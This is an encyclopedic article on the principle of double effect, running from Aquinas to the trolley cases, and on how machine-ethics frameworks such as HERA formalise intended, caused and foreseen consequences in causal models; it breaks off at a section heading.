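# Intended and foreseen consequences in formal judgements of whether an action is acceptable

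## Double effect and causal models of action

The principle of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy for judging actions that do both good and harm. It holds that a harm may be acceptable as a proportionate side effect of pursuing something good, even where the same harm would not be acceptable as the action's goal or as a means to it. "Acceptable" means allowed by whichever ethical principle is in use; much of the literature says "permissible". The principle comes from Catholic moral theology. More recently, researchers in machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers, have written it in logic so that a program can check an action against it.

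The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Suppose the two raids are equally certain to kill the same number of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, most people still condemn the first raid and accept the second. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the popular version of the example to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who drew on Elizabeth Anscombe's descriptions of terror bombing in the Second World War and on similar cases from Jonathan Bennett. Since the deaths are the same, the difference seems to lie in what each pilot meant to achieve, and the question is whether that can make one action acceptable and the other not.

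Any answer needs a definition of "meant to achieve", and the standard one is fairly narrow. Foot (1967) writes in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that people strictly intend the things they aim at, whether as ends or as means to those ends. They may regret the means and still intend them. They foresee but do not intend whatever else they expect to follow from the action. Jeremy Bentham called this second attitude "oblique intention", so some older texts use "intention" for both.

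### From Aquinas to Mangan

The tradition starts with a thirteenth-century passage in which Thomas Aquinas asks whether a private person may kill an attacker. In CCEL's English text, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". Self-defence can save the defender and kill the attacker. A defender who intends only to stay alive does nothing unlawful, provided they use no more force than necessary. Only someone with public authority, such as a soldier, may intend to kill, and then only for the public good.

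Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern principle, largely because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the word only for final goals, he left defenders free to choose the attacker's death as a means, which the modern principle forbids. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas, in the same passage, lets soldiers intend a killing only for the sake of the common good. Mangan argued that such a killing is intended as a means, so "intend" must cover means as well as ends there.

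That is a good argument about the word, but it does not answer a second objection. Macias (2022), in *The Double-Effect Principle*, points out that medieval lawyers had long accepted killing in self-defence, given a right aim and moderate force, so Aquinas had no dilemma to resolve. The proportion Aquinas asks for is between the force and the defence, not between a good effect and a bad one. On Macias's account, weighing good effects against bad ones belonged to a separate doctrine of the lesser evil, and the French Dominican Charles René Billuart joined the two only in the eighteenth century. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, likewise argues that the principle changed character between Aquinas and the later manuals.

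Nobody doubts that the commentators had the distinction. Cardinal Cajetan, early in the sixteenth century, illustrated it with a doctor who intends the patient's health and intends the potion as the means to it. The medicine also weakens the patient. That weakness follows from the cure, but the doctor does not intend it. Later theologians carried the idea from self-defence to civilian deaths in war and to cooperation in other people's wrongdoing, and Jean-Pierre Gury's manual of 1850 set it out as a general rule for the whole of moral theology. Mangan's own statement of the rule has four conditions, all of which must hold at once. In plain words:

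1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a serious enough reason, in proportion to the harm, for letting the bad effect happen.

The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions, because the deaths are how the raid is supposed to weaken the enemy. The tactical bomber can meet the first three, and the verdict then depends on the fourth, which concerns how much the target matters and how many people will die. The second condition concerns what a person intends and the third concerns how one effect causes another, so checking both requires two kinds of information.

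Under the principle of double effect, a harm can be unacceptable even if nobody intended it, though people often misread the principle on this point. Foot gives the example, which she describes as real, of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They wanted only the money, and the deaths were no part of their plan. They are still as much murderers as a gang of imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create business for themselves. Earning a living does not justify killing the customers, whether as a means or as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Aiming at pain relief and merely foreseeing the death does not excuse the doctor.

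Many versions of the principle also require people to keep the side effect as small as they can. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that those who cause a foreseen harm must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. A tactical bomber who could spare the civilians by flying lower, but does not, has a weaker case than the comparison with the terror bomber alone suggests.

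### The trolley cases

Foot's paper is also the source of the trolley problem. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compares the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, but most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

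Double effect gives a reason for the difference, which Foot illustrates by imagining that the victim does not die as expected. If the man on the track saves himself by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver is relieved and does not go on to kill him. The judge, however, must find another way to kill the innocent man if hanging him proves difficult, because the plan depends on his death.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added the two cases that later writers mostly use. In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track with one workman on it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. Thomson thinks that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong.

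She also considers a test for whether an agent uses one person to save the others. Imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. Could the agent still save the five? At the switch the answer is yes, since an empty side track serves just as well. On the footbridge it is no, since without the large man there is nothing to stop the trolley. (Whether his death is then a means, or only his bulk, is a well-known difficulty for double effect.)

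Thomson does not trust the test because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one workman would stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman to be there, but Thomson finds it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. She explains the cases by appealing to rights, and Foot by appealing to the difference between a duty not to injure and a duty to give aid. Neither of the philosophers who devised these cases ends up resting her verdict on double effect, although the cases have become its standard illustrations.

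### Actions, consequences and mechanisms

Thomson's test removes something from a situation and works out what would then have happened. The formal models do this more rigorously. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) justifies such a method on the grounds that nobody can assign praise or blame without some account of how the agent's conduct brought about the outcome. The account has to concern particular events, such as whether this person's pressing of this switch lit this room, and not general regularities about switches and rooms.

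Most of what follows uses the formalism from *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that checks actions against several ethical principles, including double effect. It represents a situation as a causal agency model, whose six parts are actions, consequences, mechanisms, intentions, utilities and options. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a similar model that adds background variables for the circumstances, such as whether it is day.

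Actions, circumstances and consequences are all variables that are either true or false. The modeller sets the actions and circumstances from outside. Each consequence gets its value from a mechanism, an equation that states when the consequence holds. Dennis and Fisher give this example:

`people_can_see := day or lights_on`

In a causal model of action, every consequence has exactly one mechanism. For example, people can see if it is day, or if the lights are on, or both, which can be written as "see := day or lights". The sign ":=" works in one direction only, so switching on the lights lets people see at night, but handing out night-vision goggles would not switch on the lights.

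Mechanisms may not be circular. Suppose a model contained two consequences, each of which held exactly when the other did. The equations would be satisfied if both were true or if both were false, so the model would not determine which was the case. Without circles, the model always determines which consequences hold, and a program can compute them in stages. It first computes the consequences that depend only on actions and circumstances, then those that also depend on the first batch, and so on until none remain.

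Utilities are numbers the modeller chooses to represent how good or bad an action or consequence is. They are positive for good, negative for bad and zero for indifferent. In HERA the absence of a consequence can also have a utility, so a death might count as −1 and the same person's survival as +1.

An option is one complete choice open to the agent, together with everything that follows from it in the model. In HERA, each option contains exactly one action, and refraining counts as an action. Dennis and Fisher adopt the same rule in their definition, but their worked example breaks it. In that example, a house that can turn on its lights and attempt an evacuation has four options: lights alone, evacuation alone, both, or neither. Allowing an option to contain several actions is more useful, since real choices often combine them.

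### Finding a cause by removing it

To find out what an action caused, the modeller intervenes: force one variable to a chosen value, ignore whatever mechanism it had, and recompute the rest. A but-for cause is then easy to define. X is a but-for cause of Y if both hold, and if Y no longer holds once an intervention has made X false. In symbols, for a model M and an option w, the two requirements are

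M, w ⊨ X ∧ Y  and  M{¬X}, w ⊨ ¬Y

where "⊨" means that the formula to its right is true in the model and option to its left, "∧" means "and", "¬" means "not", and M{¬X} is the model after the intervention. The recomputing matters. In the HERA paper the printed rule, read literally, leaves every other variable at its old value, and then no effect could ever pass down a chain. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, have the workable wording, in which each variable outside the intervention still follows its own equation.

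The same paper contains a case small enough to do by hand. Someone presses a light switch in order to read a book. There is one action (pressing), one circumstance (whether the bulb is broken) and two consequences, with these mechanisms:

`light_on := press and not bulb_broken`
`can_read := light_on`

The bulb is intact and the person presses the switch. It follows from the first equation that the light comes on, and from the second that reading is then possible. Two interventions show what caused what.

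| Variable | As things are | Pressing removed | Light removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | true | **false** | true |
| bulb_broken | false | false | false |
| light_on | true | false | **false** |
| can_read | true | false | false |

The values in bold are forced. If the person does not press the switch, the light stays off and they cannot read, so the pressing is a but-for cause of both consequences. In the last column, the person still presses the switch but the light is held off, and again they cannot read. The light is therefore a but-for cause of the reading, and the pressing causes the reading through the light. A model can represent a means in this way, as a consequence through which the action brings about its end. By this method, the intact bulb is also a but-for cause, since breaking it would have left the person in the dark. A model will usually contain many but-for causes that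 nobody would think to mention.

The method can also find too few causes. In the earlier mechanism for people being able to see, suppose someone turns on the lights at noon. People could see just as well by daylight, so the lights are not a but-for cause of anyone's seeing. That result is sensible, but the same reasoning is much harder to accept in an example that Lindner and Bentzen give, where an agent shoots a man who is already about to die of poison. He would have died without the shot, so the shot does not count as a cause of his death. They accept this limit because their own examples do not involve such cases, and they refer to Halpern's more elaborate definitions for cases that do.

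Interventions on a causal model also cannot reveal an agent's purpose. Suppose a raid destroys a munitions factory and kills the people who live beside it, and their deaths weaken the enemy's resolve. One pilot might fly the raid to destroy the factory, and another to spread terror. The mechanisms and utilities are the same in both cases. For either pilot, removing the raid removes all three consequences, and removing only the deaths restores the enemy's resolve. The model therefore has to represent purpose separately, through the intention relation, a list that pairs each available action with the consequences it is meant to achieve.

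## The intention relation and what it records

The models of the two pilots differ in only one entry, the intended consequence of the raid, which the modeller has to supply. It is the destruction of the factory for the tactical bomber and the enemy's loss of resolve for the terror bomber.

The versions described here go back to Martin Mose Bentzen's paper on social robots, *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas…* (2016), which takes its dilemma from experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics*, a set of teaching slides, describes the experiment. A robot protects people (played by other robots) who are walking towards danger. It moves in front of them, which causes slight discomfort and makes them turn away. If two people are equally far off, the robot may waver between them and save neither. The robot's movement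 causes both the discomfort and the rescue, so a record of causes alone would not show that the rescue was the robot's goal. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, therefore models intentions as sets of consequences, and notes that this makes it possible to define an unintended side effect.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) pointed out that Bentzen's version was a logic that had not been implemented as a program. HERA, which Bentzen helped build, implemented it. Some causal agency models omit intentions. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) leaves them out because it compares two principles that depend only on outcomes.

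### Pairs of actions and consequences

Dennis and Fisher define a model for double effect as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts: ⟨A, B, C, F, I, u, W⟩. A is the set of actions, B the background circumstances, C the consequences, F the mechanisms, u the utilities and W the options. The remaining part, I, is the intention relation:

I ⊆ A × C

A × C is the set of all pairs with an action in first place and a consequence in second, and I contains whichever of those pairs the modeller picks. Their smart home has two actions and five consequences, which makes ten possible pairs. They pick two:

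`(evacuation_attempt, people_leave_house)`
`(turn_on_lights, lights_on)`

An action can have several intended consequences or none, and two actions can have the same intended consequence. The definition puts no further limit on which pairs the relation can contain. A modeller could add `(evacuation_attempt, lights_on)`, even though attempting an evacuation doesn't affect the lights.

The second pair is a little odd because it changes. When Dennis and Fisher explain the notation, they pair turning on the lights with people being able to see, but in the worked example they pair it with the lights being on. Either would explain in conversation why someone flicked a switch, but the model treats them as different consequences. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because of the electricity used, and people being able to see has no stated utility, so the choice of pair can affect the verdict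 on the action.

### HERA's lists and their three constraints

Lindner and colleagues give each action its own set of literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "the five die" or "the five do not die". For n actions, the intention relation is a list of n sets, I = (I₁, …, Iₙ). In the switch case, with readable names in place of their symbols, the set for pulling the lever is

I(pull) = {pull, ¬five_die}

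Every such set has to meet three constraints:

1. Consistency: it does not contain both a variable and its negation.
2. Own action: it contains the action itself.
3. Influence: the action causally influences every consequence in the set.

Consistency rules out a bystander who pulls the lever both to save the five and to kill them. It applies to each action's set of intentions separately, so pulling and refraining may have opposite aims. It also excludes only direct contradictions. In the light-switch model, reading is possible exactly when the light is on, so no option could fulfil the set {press, light_on, ¬can_read}, but the set still passes.

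Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, explain the own-action constraint as recording that pulling the lever is voluntary. It rules out a model in which someone stumbles against the lever and diverts the trolley by accident. Dennis and Fisher's form of the relation has no equivalent constraint, because the second member of each pair must be a consequence, and an action is not a consequence.

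The influence constraint separates intentions from mere hopes, and it would exclude the stray pair of the evacuation attempt and the lights. On the natural reading of the definition, one variable influences another if a chain of dependence links them. A variable depends on another if, for at least one setting of everything else in its equation, switching the other changes it. This is a weaker link than but-for causation, as HERA's boat case shows. An overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea:

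`ship_sinks := not throw`
`biggest_dies := throw or ship_sinks`
`others_die := ship_sinks`

The biggest person dies whatever the crew does, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of the death. The death still depends on the throwing, because if the ship were held afloat, the throwing would determine whether that person died. A murderous crew could therefore have `biggest_dies` in its set. That seems right, since people can mean to kill someone who is about to die anyway.

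The constraint also ignores the direction of the influence. It allows {pull, five_die} because pulling the lever influences whether the five die, even though pulling saves them. This too has a use, since it could describe a would-be killer who has misunderstood the lever.

The model handles refraining less well. Lindner and Möllney keep the refraining action out of every mechanism, so that refraining never causes anything. Because it then influences nothing, its set can contain only itself. One bystander might leave the lever alone out of horror at killing anyone, and another because he wants the five dead. The model gives both the set {refrain}, so it cannot represent a person who deliberately lets harm happen for the sake of the harm.

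HERA's modellers do not always follow that arrangement. Möllney's (2019) bachelor's thesis at Freiburg, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, includes the model files for several dilemmas. In one, terrorists plan to fly a plane with 100 passengers into a building with 500 people inside, and the government can shoot it down over a desert. The passengers die either way, and their deaths have the mechanism "shoot or refrain". Because refraining influences their deaths, the constraint would allow those deaths as an aim of refraining, but Möllney lists only the refraining itself.

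### Survival and conditional aims

Because HERA accepts negated variables, it can list "the five do not die" directly. The pair form takes its consequences from C, which contains only plain variables. A modeller who wants to record the same aim there has to add a consequence for survival:

`five_survive := not five_die`

The pair is then `(pull, five_survive)`. The +5 utility must also go on the new variable, because Dennis and Fisher assign utilities only to variables, whereas HERA can assign +5 to the five not dying. A modeller can also avoid the problem by choosing variable names carefully. Möllney's file for the switch case uses a variable for the deaths of the five and lists its negation, while the file for the footbridge case uses a variable for their survival and lists it without negation.

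Neither form can directly express an aim with an "if" in it. In *Logically complex intentions*, Pruss (2020) repeats an example from his earlier work. A peanut farmer who hates people with severe allergies slips peanuts into Jones's food, so that she will die if she has such an allergy. In Pruss's description, the farmer intends the conditional but does not intend Jones's death. A set of literals would misreport this plan whether it included her death or left it out. The modeller could instead list an extra consequence, defined to hold unless Jones is allergic and survives. This would work formally, but the list would still omit her death, even though the farmer put peanuts in her food to kill her if he could. In the earlier paper, Pruss concluded that double effect should concern what people accomplish, not what they intend.

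### Ends without the steps towards them

HERA's examples list each action's final goal but not the steps that lead to it. In one, a care robot looks after the elderly Mr Smith, who will not exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes this, becomes motivated, exercises and ends up healthy. The table shows the chain in each model beside the intended consequences, leaving out the entry for the action itself.

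| Case | Chain in the model | Intended consequence listed | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying robot (Lindner and colleagues) | lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health | health | false belief, motivation, exercise |
| Boat (Lindner and colleagues) | throw → ship stays afloat → three others survive | three others survive | ship stays afloat |
| Footbridge (Möllney) | push → large man dies → five survive | five survive | large man dies |
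| Switch (Lindner and colleagues) | pull → five survive | five survive | none |

On Foot's definition, people strictly intend their means as well as their ends, so the robot intends Mr Smith's false belief and the person on the footbridge intends whatever the plan requires of the large man. HERA's sets are narrower. The constraints would permit the longer set, {lie, false_belief, motivated, exercises, healthy}, but do not require it. HERA can use the shorter sets because its version of double effect has a separate condition on harmful means, which follows the causal links and does not use the intention relation. "Intended" in these examples therefore means something close to "aimed at as an end". Dennis and Fisher's pair for the lights, by contrast, lists a means rather than the end. It lists the lights being on, which is a step towards people seeing and getting out.

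Such choices can decide a verdict. Lindner and Bentzen's related model of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means gives each action a list of goals instead of intentions. In their example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. If Celia's happiness is the only goal, the gift fails the test, since Bob uses Alice to please Celia. It passes if Alice's happiness is also on the list, even though the flowers, the mechanisms and everyone's reactions are the same. A modeller needs a rule for deciding which steps belong on the list, and the definitions do not provide one.

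### Degrees, reasons and failed attempts

The intention relation lists an action's intended consequences but doesn't record how strongly each one is wanted. If a pilot mainly wants to destroy the factory and would also quite like to frighten the population, both aims are listed in the same way. The utilities don't record this difference either, because they measure only how good an outcome is.

HERA can represent uncertainty by assigning a probability to each model in a set. Lindner and colleagues use this for a robot's uncertainty about what people value, and leave uncertainty about intentions to future work. The same method could be used with one model for each pilot, giving a probability of 0.7 to the model in which the raid is aimed at the factory and 0.3 to the one in which it is aimed at morale. But those probabilities would describe an observer's doubt about the pilot, not a pilot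 with mixed motives.

The relation also does not record whether an agent intends one consequence in order to bring about another. Suppose the terror bomber's list contains both the civilians' deaths and the enemy's loss of resolve. A pilot who hates the civilians and regards the effect on morale as a bonus would have the same list. The mechanisms show that the deaths produce the loss of resolve, but not which of the two was the pilot's goal.

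The list of intended consequences belongs to the action, so it does not change with the situation. Turning on the lights has the same intended consequences at noon, at midnight and during a fire. If one action can serve two purposes on different occasions, the modeller has to build two models or define two actions with identical effects. The pilots also have to be modelled in one of these two ways.

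The relation does not record failure either. In Lindner and Möllney's logic, the statement "p is intended" is true exactly when p is in the chosen action's set, whether or not p comes about. Suppose the smart home attempts an evacuation at night with the lights off. Nobody can see, so nobody leaves, but people leaving the house is still an intended consequence of the attempt. This is right, since failing at something does not mean that one never tried. But to find out whether an attempt succeeded, a program has to work through the mechanisms and compare the result with the set of intended consequences.

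### Whose intention it is

Lindner and colleagues read the formula for intention as "consequence c is intended by the agent". They acknowledge the limitation that their models do not explicitly contain agents. This hardly matters in the trolley cases, since the agent is obviously the bystander. It is less clear who the agent is in the care robot case, because a person wrote the list that gives Mr Smith's health as the purpose of the lie.

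When Dennis and Fisher explain the smart home, they describe their own purposes. They wanted it to attempt an evacuation because there was a fire, and to turn on the lights so that people could see. This fits their view that such systems are not full moral agents, which leaves developers and deployers responsible for the reasoning. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues considered leaving users to specify the goals. Users do this in the Kantian version of HERA, where they state the goals of each action in a relation of the same shape, G ⊆ A × C. Users found this difficult because it takes a good grasp of the causal network. The researchers' own system, Juno, instead takes one set of system goals and derives each action's goals from it. The researchers also ask who counts as a stakeholder when people write their values into such a system, and who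 gets left out.

The designer and the user can easily disagree about what an action is for. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a house that can turn on a video game for a child shortly before Christmas. The game keeps the child quiet, but the example counts playing it as bad for the child. A designer might have built the function to entertain children, with keeping them quiet as a side effect, while the child's mother might use it only to keep the child quiet. The system records only the intention that somebody typed in.

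Bentzen's conference abstract describes a framework with several agents, each with their own actions and intentions, so every intention at least belongs to a particular agent. HERA and Dennis and Fisher have one list of intentions per action and don't specify whose they are. Naming the agent would help readers interpret a verdict, because "the designer did not intend this harm" and "the user did not intend this harm" are different claims, and people may want to hold different parties to account in each case.

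### Options that combine two actions

Both definitions attach intentions to single actions, so neither specifies what a combined option is meant to achieve. In Dennis and Fisher's example, one such option is for the house to turn on the lights and also attempt an evacuation.

If a combined action inherits both actions' lists of intended consequences, the house intends the lights to be on and the people to leave. This is accurate but omits that the house turns on the lights so that the people can leave, which is the reason for combining the two actions. Merging lists can also produce a contradiction. If someone opens a window to cool a room and turns on the heating to warm it, each list is consistent, but the merged one contains both "the room is warm" and its negation, which breaks HERA's consistency constraint.

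The alternative is to treat the combination as an action in its own right, with its own list. Bentzen and colleagues' Christmas example has this structure. The house can turn on the video game, turn on the game and remind the mother that she has not wrapped the presents, or do nothing. She watches her favourite television show if the house only turns on the game, and wraps the presents if it also reminds her. If the list for the game alone includes her watching the show, a combined option that inherited this list would include it too, even though the reminder is meant to get her to do something else. A separate list can leave out her watching the show and include her wrapping the presents.

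This takes extra work. Eight devices that a house can switch on in any combination give 256 options, including doing nothing, and each option needs its own list. The mechanisms also have to mention the new actions, so that the lights come on if the house chooses "lights" or "lights and evacuation". The modeller must also decide how to treat doing nothing. HERA makes refraining an action that intends itself, while Dennis and Fisher's example has no such action, so the option of doing neither has no intended consequences.

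## Intended, caused and foreseen consequences

An action has four sets of consequences: those that were intended, those that are true after the action, those the action caused, and those the agent or designer foresaw, meaning that they expected the action to have them. Every consequence the action caused is also true after it, because the but-for test requires the effect to hold. The definitions require no other relation between the sets.

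Most of the cases in the table below come from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defining intention for AI systems. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die even with it, and the patient dies. A spy sends a signal to lure a submarine into a minefield. The signal never arrives, but the submarine picks a direction at random and enters the minefield anyway. The last case, the sunrise, comes from *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991).

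| Action | Consequence | True | Caused | Foreseen | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob starts the fire | Alice's car burns | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Louis runs over the pedestrian | his uncle dies | yes | yes | no | no |
| The robot operates | the patient survives | no | no | no | yes |
| The spy sends the signal | the submarine enters the minefield | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Someone visits the dentist | the sun rises | yes | no | no | no |

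Any two of the sets differ somewhere in the table. The patient at the dentist expects the sun to rise, but not as a result of the visit.

The entry for Louis depends on how the modeller describes the action. HERA requires actions to be voluntary, and Louis did not choose to lose control, so a modeller might treat the whole drive as the action. Louis set out to kill his uncle and expected the drive to lead to the uncle's death. The uncle did die, and would have lived if Louis had stayed at home. On this description, the death belongs to all four sets, even though Louis killed him by accident. For the killing to be intentional, the death would also have to come about in roughly the way Louis planned.

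### The man thrown overboard

In HERA's boat dilemma, the crew can save the other passengers only by throwing the biggest person into the sea. The dilemma has an awkward result because what is true differs from what an action caused. The first column of values below shows what happens if the crew throw him, and the second removes the throw to apply the but-for test. The modeller forces the values in bold.

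| Variable | Crew throw him | Throw removed | Throw removed, ship kept afloat |
|---|---|---|---|
| throw | true | **false** | **false** |
| ship_sinks | false | true | **false** |
| biggest_dies | true | true | false |
| others_die | false | true | false |

He dies in both of the first two columns, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. The ship staying afloat is not one either, because he would still have died if it had sunk. The model therefore contains no but-for cause of his death.

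This is troubling because throwing someone into the sea to drown is clearly killing them. The result would be the same if the crew did it out of spite. It is reasonable to think that the man is no worse off, since he dies either way, and HERA's Pareto principle captures this. It rules out an option if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none, so it permits the throw, which saves the other three people, and forbids refraining. But that is a reason to accept the killing, not to deny that it took place.

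Lindner and colleagues use the but-for result to explain why double effect also permits the throw. They write that the throw might look like a harmful means but did not cause the death. That explanation is unnecessary, because their rule on means tests whether a harm caused a benefit. When `biggest_dies` is forced to be false, the ship still stays afloat and the others still live, so the man's death does not save them in this model.

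The result does matter when HERA adds up the utilities of what the action caused. The total must be more than zero. The three survivors count +3 and the death −1, so the throw passes with a total of 3 without the death or 2 with it. With only one other passenger, worth +1, the totals would be 1 and 0, and the throw would pass only because the death didn't count.

A fuller definition of actual cause would count the throw as a cause of the man's death. One of the definitions developed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern lets the modeller remove the suspected cause while holding chosen variables at the values they actually had. The ship actually stayed afloat, and if the modeller keeps it afloat and removes the throw, as in the last column, the man lives. If someone turns on the lights at noon, the daylight and the lights together are a cause of people seeing, but the lights alone are not,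 because people can still see without them when the daylight is held fixed.

A modeller who wants to keep the simpler but-for test could instead add a consequence for dying before the ship would have sunk. That consequence depends only on the throw, so the test would count it as caused by the throw. The modeller would then have to decide how bad it is to die a few minutes early.

### Foresight in a model without uncertainty

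Neither HERA's basic models nor Dennis and Fisher's record beliefs. Dennis and Fisher also require all the options in a model to share the same background facts, so the options differ only in what the house does. For example, it is either day in all of them or night in all of them, and the house never has to choose while the time of day is uncertain. Since the mechanisms are deterministic, the foreseen consequences of an action are the same as its actual consequences in the model, so the models have no separate set for them.

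Suppose one bystander at the switch can see the workman on the side track, and another cannot because the track curves out of sight. Both pull the lever to save the five, and both kill him. Their models have the same mechanism, `one_dies := pull`, the same utilities and the same intended consequences. The modeller could delete the death from the second bystander's model to match what that bystander expected, but the model would then be wrong about what happened. A program choosing its next action can only use its expectations, so a single model may be enough for it. Judging someone afterwards requires a record of both what they expected and what happened.

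Ward and colleagues allow for this by using the same kind of causal model to represent either the agent's beliefs about the world or the world itself. Louis believes the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, but they are the same person. A modeller with both versions could take the foreseen consequences from the model of Louis's beliefs and the true and caused ones from the model of the world.

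HERA's single model represents what its designer foresaw. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the related concern that people have to construct these causal graphs in advance and that the agent cannot change them in response to new information or a new environment. If a designer forgets that the way out of a house runs past the boiler, the model will not include that danger during a fire, however obvious it is to the people inside.

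### Probabilities over models

Lindner and colleagues use the "cake or death" problem to show how HERA's probabilities over models work. In this problem, a robot can bake a cake or kill three people but is unsure which of these things people value. It starts with four equally likely models. It sees someone praise a cake and later sees someone condemn a death. The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the models.

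| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bad, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Cakes good, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Cakes bad, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cakes good, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot calculates its confidence that an action is acceptable by adding up the probabilities of the models in which the chosen principle permits it. Under double effect, its confidence in baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there. Its confidence in killing stays at 0.5 after the praise for the cake and falls to 0.2 after the condemnation.

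All four models agree about what the actions do. In each, killing causes three deaths, and the only uncertainty is whether that is good. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work, but the same method could represent it. A bystander who thinks there is probably someone on the side track might assign a probability of 0.9 to a model in which pulling the lever kills a workman and 0.1 to one in which the track is empty. The workman's death then has a foreseen probability of 0.9. The modeller still needs a threshold above which a consequence counts as foreseen. The modeller also needs a separate model of what actually happened, because the probabilities describe only beliefs.

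Adding up verdicts also ignores how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Suppose an action is harmless and acceptable in a model with probability 0.99, and forbidden in the remaining model because it kills someone. The robot's confidence that the action is acceptable is 0.99, and it would be the same if the action killed a thousand people in that remaining model.

### Bratman's tests for an intention

Philosophers have tried to distinguish intended consequences from merely foreseen ones by their role in a person's thinking. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people are planning creatures whose intentions are typically parts of their plans. Intentions therefore differ from desires. Someone who knows there is time for only one can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot sensibly intend both.

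Bratman's work suggests three tests for whether an agent intends a consequence, and *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds a formal logic on them. An agent who intends something works out how to achieve it, rejects plans that are incompatible with it, and checks on progress and tries again after a failure. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill civilians, perhaps by finding out when they will be at home. He will turn down another mission that would empty the town that night, and he may come back if the civilians reach their shelters. The tactical bomber does none of this to bring about civilian deaths, and his plan stays the same if the civilians leave before the raid.

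These tests could help a modeller decide what belongs in the intention relation. HERA's list for the care robot's lie contains Mr Smith's health but not his false belief. A robot that planned as people do would have to find a lie he would believe, avoid revealing the truth, and try again if he wasn't convinced. It would therefore intend the false belief by all three tests. The tests give a different result for the crew of the boat, at least if all they want is to lighten it. They need the biggest person off the boat, but they would have no reason to go after him if another vessel picked him up.

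The tests sometimes give different results. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous person who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Each game is hard, so it is sensible to try for both to improve his odds of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without strictly having intended to do it. A HERA list could contain both hits, because its consistency constraint excludes only direct contradictions. The list would then record what the player aims at, which is slightly broader than what Bratman means by intention.

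Another puzzle is how someone can choose an action knowing it will cause harm without intending the harm. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview and treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, because a proper decision would include leaving the child at school. But Rozeboom follows Bratman in denying that people intend everything they decide, so the father can decide to leave the child there without intending it. A causal agency model can represent this distinction because the chosen option includes everything that follows from the action, while the intention relation picks out only some of it.

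### The side-effect problem

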